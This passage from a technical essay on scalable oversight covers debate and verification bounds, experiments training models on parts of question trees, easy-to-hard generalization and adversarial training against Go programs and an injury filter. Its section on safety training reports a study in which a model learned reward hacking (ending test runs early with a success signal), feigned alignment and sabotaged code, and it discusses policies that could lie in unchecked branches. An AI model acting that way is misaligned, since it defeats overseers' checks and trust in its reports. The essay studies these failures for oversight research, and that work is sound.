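The proof holds however much computing power or knowledge Alice has, because the bound covers every set of sub-answers she might falsify. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, she can benefit from knowing more than Bob about where the flaw is. The bound also applies separately to each debate, so she gains nothing by changing her argument between debates.

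If judges never erred, an honest Alice who could answer all the sub-questions and keep her argument within the limit would win every debate, so a single loss would expose a wrong Alice. But if judges are wrong about a random 1 per cent of leaves, an honest Alice has only about a 5 per cent chance of winning all 293 debates. One would then have to compare loss rates. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice loses 1 per cent of debates and a wrong one loses at least 2.5 per cent. About 1,500 debates are enough to tell them apart with 99 per cent reliability.

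### A limit that applies to every checker

To test whether a cleverer Bob would need fewer human judgements, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* merges Bob and the judge into one checker. This checker sees the whole tree, can question Alice without limit, and chooses each leaf based on the answers so far.

Suppose every node has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker asks for at most m human judgements. The theorem states that there is another possible set of human judgements that reverses the top answer but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − δ in both cases therefore needs

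m ≥ (1 − 2δ)ρ^d.

For 99 per cent reliability with ρ^d = 64, this means at least 63 judgements, so the 293 debates are less than five times the minimum possible. If all 99 sub-claims must be true at each of three levels, the checker needs about 951,000 judgements, nearly one for every leaf.

The proof spreads errors thinly across the leaves. For a given set of human judgements, the checker opens each leaf with some probability, and opens at most m leaves on average. The sensitivities of the levels multiply, so the sensitivity of the whole tree is at least ρ^d. A random set of leaves can therefore be chosen so that flipping them all reverses the top answer and each leaf is included with probability at most ρ^(−d). On average, the checker opens at most m/ρ^d leaves from this random set, so at least one specific set also meets this bound.

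If we reverse the human judgements on that set and Alice behaves exactly as before, the checker can detect the change only by opening a reversed leaf. This happens with probability at most m/ρ^d.

This result assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning the checker can learn what a person would say about a leaf only by asking them. It also assumes that every leaf is a different question. If all the leaves were the same question, one answer would apply to the whole tree. Checking could also be easier if the leaves were different but closely related, because the proof allows any combination of answers, including ones that no person would give.

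The bound applies to a particular tree, so it doesn't rule out a more robust way of splitting the same question. It also counts both Bob's and the judge's questions about human judgement, so it applies to the total amount of checking, not just the checking people do. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge opens only one leaf, but Bob has to work through all 970,299.

Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen suggest two ways to get past the limit. A protocol might make better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or it might relax the black-box assumption. Classical proof systems gain much of their power by inspecting how a computation works. Li et al. consider this implausible for debate, because it would mean more or less reading the code of human judgement.

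### Checking without a second debater

Some protocols don't use Bob. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Their verifier questions only Alice. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown that this can't work efficiently for every computation that queries a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier has to check them all.

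Chen and colleagues therefore consider computations whose result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers change. In one protocol, Alice carries out the whole computation and records every question she asks the black box, along with its answer. She sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents her from changing it later, and proves that the recorded answers lead to her result. The verifier then opens 2/ε entries at random and checks them against the black box.

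If the result is false, more than a share ε of the entries must be false. The chance that every check misses them is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e^(−2) ≈ 0.135.

For ε = 1 per cent, this takes 200 checks, and 459 checks reduce the chance to 1 per cent, however long the record is. A clean random sample normally gives only an upper limit on the error rate. Here, it also supports the final result, because an error rate below that limit can't change the result.

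This form of robustness corresponds to giving every leaf the same weight. In the tree with 66 of 99 papers at each level, equal weights would require about 3.4 times as many checks as Bob's weights, because some checks are wasted on papers that Alice has conceded. Alice also has to work through the entire computation, whose structure must be fixed in advance, whereas in the sampling debate she unfolds only the path that Bob draws.

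The fingerprint relies on unproven assumptions in cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids these assumptions by saving the model's state and restoring it before each question. The model then can't adapt its answer to the other questions, much like the saved copy of a debater in cross-examination. The protection fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier does not reset.

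Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a classifier for handwritten digits as the black box. The verifier typically needed about 76 queries to limit the probability of accepting a false result to one in 2⁴⁰, even though the largest computation called the classifier 67 million times. By the formula above, 76 random checks can achieve this only if roughly 30 per cent of the answers must be wrong before the result changes. The experiment shows that the method can run at scale, but it tested only very robust computations and involved no human judges.

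Chen and colleagues also found a way to check fragile computations with a single query if the black box's answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from limited powers of its input. Alice commits to one polynomial that lists her questions and another that lists the answers. The verifier checks them at a random point, which need not correspond to any of the original questions. Two different polynomials of degree D agree on at most D points, so even one false answer causes a mismatch at almost every point. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance of missing the false answer is less than one in 10³².

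This result avoids the earlier limit because the black box can no longer give arbitrary combinations of answers. One can convert a database into the required form, but human judgement is harder to convert because the verifier needs answers at points that don't correspond to any meaningful question, and a person can't judge those.

### How the guarantee differs from the earlier one

The soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate holds only on average, so a policy could still get every question of a rare kind, such as those about tunnelling, wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in their July 2026 revision that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. The sampling protocol, from four of the same researchers, gives a guarantee for each question. If Alice answers a tunnelling question incorrectly, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching her in each debate on that question.

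The earlier result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits first and Bob's best reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. In the sampling protocol, following the rules honestly is meant to be a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other side does, so Bob should not need to know Alice's strategy.

For Bob, this is only approximately true. If he knew which sub-claim was false, he could do better in a single debate by choosing it. But with enough repetitions, he also wins almost every time by sampling at random, so knowing more would help him very little.

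Bob's task is also simpler. For a vote over 99 papers, which is far too wide for the strategy in the earlier proof, he only needs to count the papers Alice claims. More complicated aggregators can have a huge number of sensitive blocks, but if the aggregator is simple and explicit, an ordinary program can play Bob, so there is no need to train a good enough opponent.

### Whether useful arguments are robust

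None of these theorems shows how many important questions have robust arguments. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks meet their condition. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or taking the majority of several people's answers, but this removes only random errors.

Some questions are fragile by nature, meaning that one flaw can make the answer false. For example, a single bad line can falsify the claim that a program has no back doors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most fragile arguments will turn out to be mathematical. Debaters could then prove those parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for claims based on many pieces of evidence. This wouldn't help with fragile claims that rest on human judgement, such as the claim that every passage of a contract is fair.

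A robust aggregator can also be inaccurate, as in the vote over tram projects whose figures all came from one database. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine such correlated evidence. In the sampling protocol, Bob has no grounds to object if every paper passes the agreed test.

### When the judges share a mistake

In the theorems, a leaf is correct if it agrees with human judgement. Suppose 17 of Alice's 66 papers tried hundreds of subgroups and reported only the most striking result, and the judges don't recognise this as a flaw. If the judge rules on each paper directly, Bob draws a flawed paper in about a quarter of debates, but the judge accepts it every time, so Alice never loses, however many debates they run.

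If judges spot the flaw one time in ten, running more debates helps. In the three-level example, Bob's chance of winning a debate falls from at least 1 in 64 to at least 1 in 640, and a 99 per cent chance of catching the flaw takes about 2,900 debates instead of 293.

Shared mistakes can also defeat an honest Alice. Suppose 66 papers support her, but judges wrongly reject ten of them. If she claims only the other 56, seven errors are enough to overturn the majority, so ρ rises to 8 and she loses under a limit of 4, even though she is right and still has a majority. If she claims all 66, she risks losing whenever Bob draws one of the ten.

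In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving explains that if people are consistently wrong about one kind of question, an argument has to reach its conclusion through different questions. In the example, Alice might have to support the statistical assumption with new data or a simulation.

Irving's proposal to let Bob overrule a small share of human judgements would push Alice towards such arguments. But he expects debaters with limited computing power could account only for blind spots they can describe efficiently. The saved copy of Bob that decides which judgements to overrule would also have to think through very many questions in advance. Building up its decisions during the debate might help, but Irving wasn't sure how to do this, because the same question can appear in different branches.

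Researchers also have to find out where people's blind spots are. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* examines one likely source, strong prior beliefs about subjects such as COVID-19 and climate change. AI systems may also make mistakes that people have no experience of spotting. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research agents' errors to differ from human ones, and expect people to be unable to evaluate some of the agents' arguments. In that case, judges' low error rate on papers written by people would be weak evidence of how well they assess the agents' work.

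### What training would add

Training may not find honesty even when honesty is the best strategy. With ρ^d = 64, a wrong Alice may still win 63 debates out of 64, while an honest one wins them all, so training has to detect a small difference in reward. If a rare kind of question comes up only ten times in training, with one debate each, there can be an 85 per cent chance that Bob never catches a policy that answers all ten falsely.

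The guarantee for individual questions is more useful after training. If a question mattered enough, the city council could run 293 debates on it before relying on the answer. If the argument met the limit and the judges were right about the leaves, this would work even against a policy that had behaved honestly throughout training and lied for the first time on this question.

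## Experiments that train models on part of a tree

The theorems about debate do not predict how a policy trained on some nodes will answer at others. Researchers have studied this with toy problems, novels, debates, exam questions and coding tasks. The two experiments closest to training a model on a whole question tree date from 2018 and 2021. Their models were far weaker than today's, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

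### Amplification on algorithmic tasks, 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five problems that a short program can split correctly. In one, the policy received a function on six-bit strings and had to sum its values over every string matching a pattern such as 0??1??, where each question mark stands for either bit. The program replaced the first question mark with 0, then with 1, and added the two answers. A pattern of six question marks is therefore the top of a binary tree with 64 leaves. In another problem, the policy had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links.

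The policy was never given correct answers to the questions that needed splitting. The program could look up single facts, such as one value of the function, and these were always right, but every other sub-answer came from the policy. Training began with small problems and moved to larger ones once the policy matched at least 85 per cent of its training targets. The policy's own sub-answers had helped produce those targets, so a consistently mistaken policy could in principle have passed this test.

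The policy learned all five tasks. At worst, it learned somewhat more slowly than a model trained on correct answers, and it used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program for each task, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. So a policy can learn from its own sub-answers without errors building up, at least if the splits are sound, the answers at the leaves are correct and training covers every kind of question.

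Christiano and colleagues chose their training questions to meet that last condition, which rules out the case of interest here. They also tested the policy only on new questions of the same kinds. Their adding problem offers a hint of what happens to rare cases. Each possible total had its own symbol, and the policy ignored most of these symbols because they appeared extremely rarely. It would presumably have wrongly answered any question with such a total, with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

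### Training on the opening of a book, 2021

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at once. A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and so on until one summary was left. The tree for an average book had about 200 leaves, 20 nodes above them and a few more above those.

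People wrote example summaries for individual nodes and chose the better of two summaries written by the model. A second model learned to predict these choices. Its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that receive more reward.

Wu and colleagues trained first on the leaves at the start of each book, then added the node that combines them, and only later used the full tree. They began this way because the higher nodes combine summaries written by the model, and those summaries were at first too poor to be worth people's time. The opening branch contains at most 14 of a book's roughly 225 nodes, or 6 per cent, and covers only the first few thousand words and none of the top levels.

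Even so, a model trained only on opening branches summarised whole books about as well as one trained on full trees. People who had read 40 popular books from 2020 gave the two models similar ratings, and automatic measures also put them close together:

| Measure | Opening branch only | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared with a reference summary (ROUGE-1) | 43.19 | 41.51 |
| Word pairs shared with a reference summary (ROUGE-2) | 10.63 | 10.46 |
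| Similarity of meaning to a reference summary (BERTScore) | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| Score of a second model answering questions from the summaries (ROUGE-L) | 21.55 | 21.03 |

This is encouraging because it suggests that training on one branch can improve a model's work on the others. A smaller observation also suggests this. The right summary for publishing details was an empty one, and the model had seen many such passages at the start of books but hardly any at the end. Even so, the passages at the end didn't seem to need filtering out.

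The tie between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because training on the full tree went badly. The last of the large full-tree models was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

- They had barely tuned the training settings for the large models.
- People agreed less about which summary was better when the text to be summarised was itself incoherent, and the quality of these texts fell towards the top of the tree.
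- Only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks were leaves, although leaves make up about nine tenths of a tree.

They could not rule out a bug or bad luck either. The opening-branch model may have kept up only because its competitor was flawed.

Although the overall scores were similar, the best full-tree model did better than the opening-branch model at higher nodes and worse at lower ones. The opening-branch model was probably weaker at the upper levels because it was not trained on them, and its better summaries of the original passages probably made up for this.

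Novels are also a favourable case because every node involves the same task, summarising a text. The tasks in the transit tree include finding a figure in the accounts, making a judgement about soil, and comparing risks. Training on one of these is less likely to help with the others.

### Errors that look correct one level up

People compared each summary only with the text the model had received, so a mistake low in the tree could pass every later check. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Every later summary that repeats this, up to the top of the tree, agrees with its input and deserves full marks.

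Someone spot-checking by the same rule would find at most one error, at the leaf, even if every summary above it mentioned a proposal. They might miss even that one, because the passage alone allows either reading. Wu and colleagues considered letting people and models consult the original text at every level, but GPT-3 couldn't process enough text at once.

Errors built up through the tree. Whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than any of the individual tasks in the tree, so good ratings on those tasks did not mean the final summary was good. Labelers reported that the model often confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency.

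The final summary can be wrong even though no single node is. For example, a novel may show resentment growing through dozens of details, each too minor for a chapter summary. If the model correctly leaves them out, the final summary misses a major theme. Spot-checking individual nodes would not find this failure, because it comes from how the program split the task.

Whenever training taught the model to summarize passages differently, it also changed the questions at higher nodes, which now contained summaries unlike those the model had trained on. This is known as compounding errors in imitation learning, and Wu and colleagues expected it to be worse higher in the tree. They did not measure it systematically, but more training on the leaves generally improved the ratings one level up.

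### Training both sides of a prover-estimator debate

In the two older experiments, a fixed program did the splitting. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), Alice learned to split claims herself. Guan and Hou describe it as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. Alice and Bob began as copies of the same Llama model with one billion parameters, and later runs used models with three and eight billion.

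Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer to a multiple-choice question about a long text was correct. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

Guan and Hou trained Bob to minimise the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is his probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. Alice earned rewards for finding parts that Bob had misjudged and for splits that led to correct final answers.

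Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her policy barely changed during training. In a debate from the run with the three-billion-parameter model, her sub-claims had little to do with the claims above them, and Bob's estimates were close to 50 per cent at every level, even though he could read the text.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, meaning that the incentives may favour a good equilibrium that training does not find. The theorems allow this, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Alice learned only once every five rounds, or 20 times in a run of 100 rounds. The run with the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds. If Alice hardly changed in so few updates, she had not yet learned to play and so had not settled into a bad equilibrium.

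The training also departed from the theoretical protocol, in which Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Bob instead learned only to give accurate probabilities. Guan and Hou list the small models, the shallow trees and the lack of direct training on good splits among the experiment's limitations. They did not test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment can't show whether a trained Alice would hide errors in branches that debates rarely reach.

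The unrelated sub-claims are still a useful warning, because a correct judgement at the leaf provides no evidence about the answer at the top if a sub-claim has nothing to do with its parent. Guan and Hou suggest solving the parts separately before training both sides together. This would mean first testing the judge on claims with known answers, then selecting coherent splits, and then training Bob until his probabilities are reliable on new claims.

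### Deeper rounds of debate and critique

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had more success in training models to debate, though only in short exchanges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on debates against itself. The debaters could read a story, while the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater was rewarded according to the judge's confidence in its side, so this stage of training did not use the correct answers. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this stage.

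Each debate had two rounds. Both sides argued for their answers in the first, then replied to each other's speeches in the second. Verdicts were equally accurate in debates with only the first round, although the second should have helped the judge if replies exposed false claims. The judge was right in 77 per cent of full debates, and in 75 per cent of cases when neither side saw the other's arguments. The gain seems to have come mainly from hearing the evidence for both answers. This offers little support for the idea that Bob would find errors over ten or twenty levels.

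Some of what the debaters learned carried over to a judge they had not trained with. Across successive versions of the model, win rates under the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with win rates under an unmodified GPT-4o. For models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, the correlation was 0.51. Training against an opponent therefore seems less likely to produce tricks that work on only one judge. But both judges were OpenAI models and could share weaknesses, and a high correlation between win rates doesn't show that the winning answers were right.

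Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, studied levels of critique, a different structure from a question tree. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question and gives a verdict, a second-level critic reads the answers and two of these critiques, and so on. They tested existing models without training them for this task, so the results are only about depth, not about how training on some levels affects others.

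When people wrote both the answers and the critiques, accuracy on 64 school mathematics questions rose from 66 per cent for people answering alone to 83, 91 and 94 per cent over three levels of critique. The increase from 91 to 94 per cent is two more correct answers. When people instead judged a model's output on harder mathematics, which the model was better at than they were, their accuracy was 69, 70 and 66 per cent at the three levels.

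AI critics mostly failed to improve on the original answers, and they did especially badly when both answers were wrong. The table shows how often two models gave the right answer at each level, on questions that they usually found hard:

| | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, one right and one wrong input | 42.3% | 46.5% | 51.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, both inputs wrong | 13.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
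| Qwen2.5 14B, one right and one wrong input | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, both inputs wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

An error that two copies share is therefore very likely to survive every level. The problem may be worse than this suggests, because Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model always got wrong, which is where systematic failures would be. They also left out such questions when people judged AI answers, so the results for people do not show whether extra levels of critique would reveal a mistake that a model makes every time.

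### From easy questions to hard ones

Training a model only on the questions in a tree that people can check may mean training it on easier questions and hoping that it does equally well on harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues describe relying on this kind of generalization and splitting the task into parts as the two main ways to train an AI agent on work that is hard to supervise. A large question tree splits the task, but it also depends on generalization because nobody checks all the parts.

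Evidence is mixed on whether ability carries over from easy to hard questions. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues, also in 2024, found that this does not always hold for models that answer questions, but that reward models trained on easy tasks could judge answers to harder ones. The reward model result is promising for question trees, where a good judge could supervise nodes that are too hard for people.

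Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a less hopeful conclusion using a finer measure of difficulty. They collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six public tests and estimated an ability θ for every model and a difficulty β for every question, using the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The chance is 88 per cent if its ability is 2 points higher and 12 per cent if it is 2 points lower. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions of each test into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every group with seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

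Training helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions, and helped less as the gap in difficulty widened. When the gap was large, training sometimes made the model worse than before. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance dropped quickly on the harder half. On another test, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones. A policy that handles difficult nodes well may therefore still fail at simple ones that its training left out.

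These results probably exaggerate how badly a well-trained policy would do. The groups were small, with about 130 questions each in a test of school mathematics and about 1,200 in MMLU-Pro, and each model was trained on only one group. Training on several levels at once might work better. The models had already learned to follow instructions and answer many kinds of questions, so a small gain from further training does not mean they performed badly.

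A second finding, more troubling for question trees, is that what people find difficult had little to do with what the models found difficult. The strongest correlation with any human measure was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics test, and several were close to zero or negative. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one mathematics test and −0.08 in another. If someone splits a question until a person finds every part easy, some parts may still be hard for the policy, and an auditor who concentrates on the nodes that people find hard could miss them.

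*EnsemW2S* (2025) reports a more positive result, in which several weaker models learned only from questions labelled at a human level and then jointly supervised a stronger model, which improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data. But measuring this improvement requires an independent way to tell which answers are right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using scalable oversight to check whether training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, though in a question tree this would mean relying on the method whose reliability is in doubt.

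### Safety training that covers only some contexts

Experiments on easy and hard questions measure ability. A policy may also give a wrong answer in an unchecked branch even though it could give the right one. The closest evidence on this comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). Its experiments used sets of contexts instead of a question tree, so no questions were split and no answer depended on the answers to sub-questions.

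MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to know what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They started with a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through additional training documents or its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks that allowed such cheating and that Anthropic had used to train its real models. For example, a program can end the test run early with a signal that means success, so the tests appear to pass even though the program doesn't work. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the task.

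As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked a simple question about its goals, it used this kind of deceptive reasoning in about half of its responses. When it worked as a programming assistant on the study's own code, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

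MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training, in which human preferences determine the reward. The training prompts resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps.

The chat prompts correspond to sampled nodes of a question tree, and the agentic tasks to nodes that training never visited. An auditor who drew thousands of random chat prompts would have found little wrong. The earlier bound on error under a new process does not apply here, because it requires training to have visited every context at least occasionally.

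The result is relevant to deception because nobody had planted a trigger or told the model to behave differently in the two settings. Training corrected its behaviour in one recognisable set of contexts but left it largely uncorrected in another. The same could happen in a transit tree if safety training covered only written answers, but some nodes required the policy to search a database or run a cost model. The policy might answer honestly in writing but tamper with the results of its searches and cost models.

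How the misbehaviour arose limits the comparison. MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked, so the 12 per cent rate does not predict how often a policy would deceive in an ordinary question tree. Safety training also began after the misbehaviour appeared. The experiment therefore shows that training in some contexts can fail to remove a problem elsewhere, but not that a policy which behaved well from the start would develop one in contexts that nobody checked.

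The spread of the misbehaviour itself is harder to reconcile with the good results from book summaries. Learning to cheat on programming tasks affected the model's answers about its goals and its willingness to help malicious people, while later safety training carried over much less well from chats to agentic tasks. One possible explanation is how similar the tasks are. The unvisited nodes of a novel call for the same kind of work as the opening, while a chat differs from an agentic task in format, length and available actions. But similarity alone doesn't explain why cheating spread so widely.

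The remedies suggest that how a model behaves elsewhere also depends on what it learns about the purpose of a task. In one remedy, called inoculation prompting, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. So even a complete list of the nodes and answers used in training would not be enough to predict how a policy will behave in the other branches.

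Preventing the cheating also worked, as did safety training on a wider range of prompts. For a question tree, wider training would mean including every kind of node on which the policy might behave differently, even rare ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues had tests that showed what was missing for agentic tasks, but developers may not have tests that show which kinds of node are missing.

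## Experiments with adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to find the kinds of node that ordinary training has missed. An attacker, which may be a person, a program or another model, searches for nodes where the policy fails. Developers train the policy on those failures, then the attacker searches for new ones. This repeats until the attacker finds nothing more or the developers run out of time or money.

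The attacker visits bad branches more often than random checks do. In the binary tree with 20 levels, an attacker who picks the correct side of each split 70 per cent of the time reaches a single flawed leaf about once in 1,250 attempts, compared with about once in a million for random checks.

Adversarial training helps only if the attacker reaches a node where the policy fails and someone recognises the failure. Obfuscated arguments prevent that recognition, so training can't correct the false answers they support.

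Failures can also become harder to find as the search goes on. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would then find the first 23, and a second year would find one more. The world is far more varied than any training procedure, so a deployed policy could still fail in ways the attacker never found.

### A losing pattern in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go lets researchers study the search by itself, because the rules determine who has won. Go is also the closest measured case of a learned policy that has to cover an exponentially large tree. Each position is a node whose question is whether the player to move can win. The answer is "yes" if at least one legal move leads to a position the opponent can't win. There are about 10^172 possible positions, so a program can train on only a tiny fraction of them.

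In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program can examine further positions before it moves. When it examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

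The attacker was another neural network, which started with no knowledge of Go and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but couldn't see the network's weights. It played early, weak versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against passing early, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

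They trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. An unpatched KataGo that examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end home computers, still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

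The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo systematically misjudges positions that contain a ring of stones. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and using it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness. All that play was like a very large set of spot-checks, but only on positions that people normally reach. Once the pattern was known, people could produce it on purpose. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help.

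### New attackers against the defended programs

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that examined just 32 positions per move. But the attacker was then trained further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network when that network examined 4,096 positions per move. It still used the ring, in a slightly different way.

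Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on attack positions.** They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had at least twice as much of this training as the version from May 2023.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** They ran the full loop nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
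- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network processes the board in small local patches, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows how often these attackers won:

| Defended program | New attacker | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
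|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

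In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

The nine-round experiment shows why a defence needs testing against attackers that played no part in its training. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it was training on, and it could still beat earlier attackers. But the separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games against the defended program at 512 positions per move. It used less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into that program.

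All nine attackers in the loop used a ring, but the rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned each one without learning to defend against rings in general. A policy trained on its mistakes about tunnels under rivers might likewise keep making the same mistakes about tunnels under railway lines.

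The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, although the attacker from the last round did much better. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. In their loop, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so a more efficient search would allow many more rounds.

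The vision transformer's defeats suggest that the local patches did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never have to correct a bad way of judging certain groups of stones. The same concern applies to debates between copies of one model.

The attackers in these experiments could play as many games as their computing power allowed and learn each result automatically. In a question tree, someone may have to judge every suspected failure, which would make the search much slower. But KataGo's weakness mattered only against an opponent who steered towards it, whereas training in a question tree can reward Alice herself for steering towards nodes where the judge accepts a false answer.

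### Injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied the loop to a task where people had to recognise the failures. They wanted to see how close they could get to a system that never makes one particular kind of mistake. Given three sentences from a story, the system had to add another in which nobody gets hurt. A language model wrote candidate sentences, and a smaller model acted as a filter, blocking any that seemed to contain an injury. The team chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training.

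A failure was an injury that the filter let through. The team looked for failures in three rounds and retrained the filter after each:

1. Contractors wrote examples by hand, looking for injuries to which the filter gave a low score. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, which added 12,514 more.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904.

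Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure. The average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, though the true value of the 44-minute estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67 minutes.

After adversarial training, the filter took twice as long to break, but a random test did not detect this improvement. Of 100,033 new story excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and the filter missed two of these both before and after the training.

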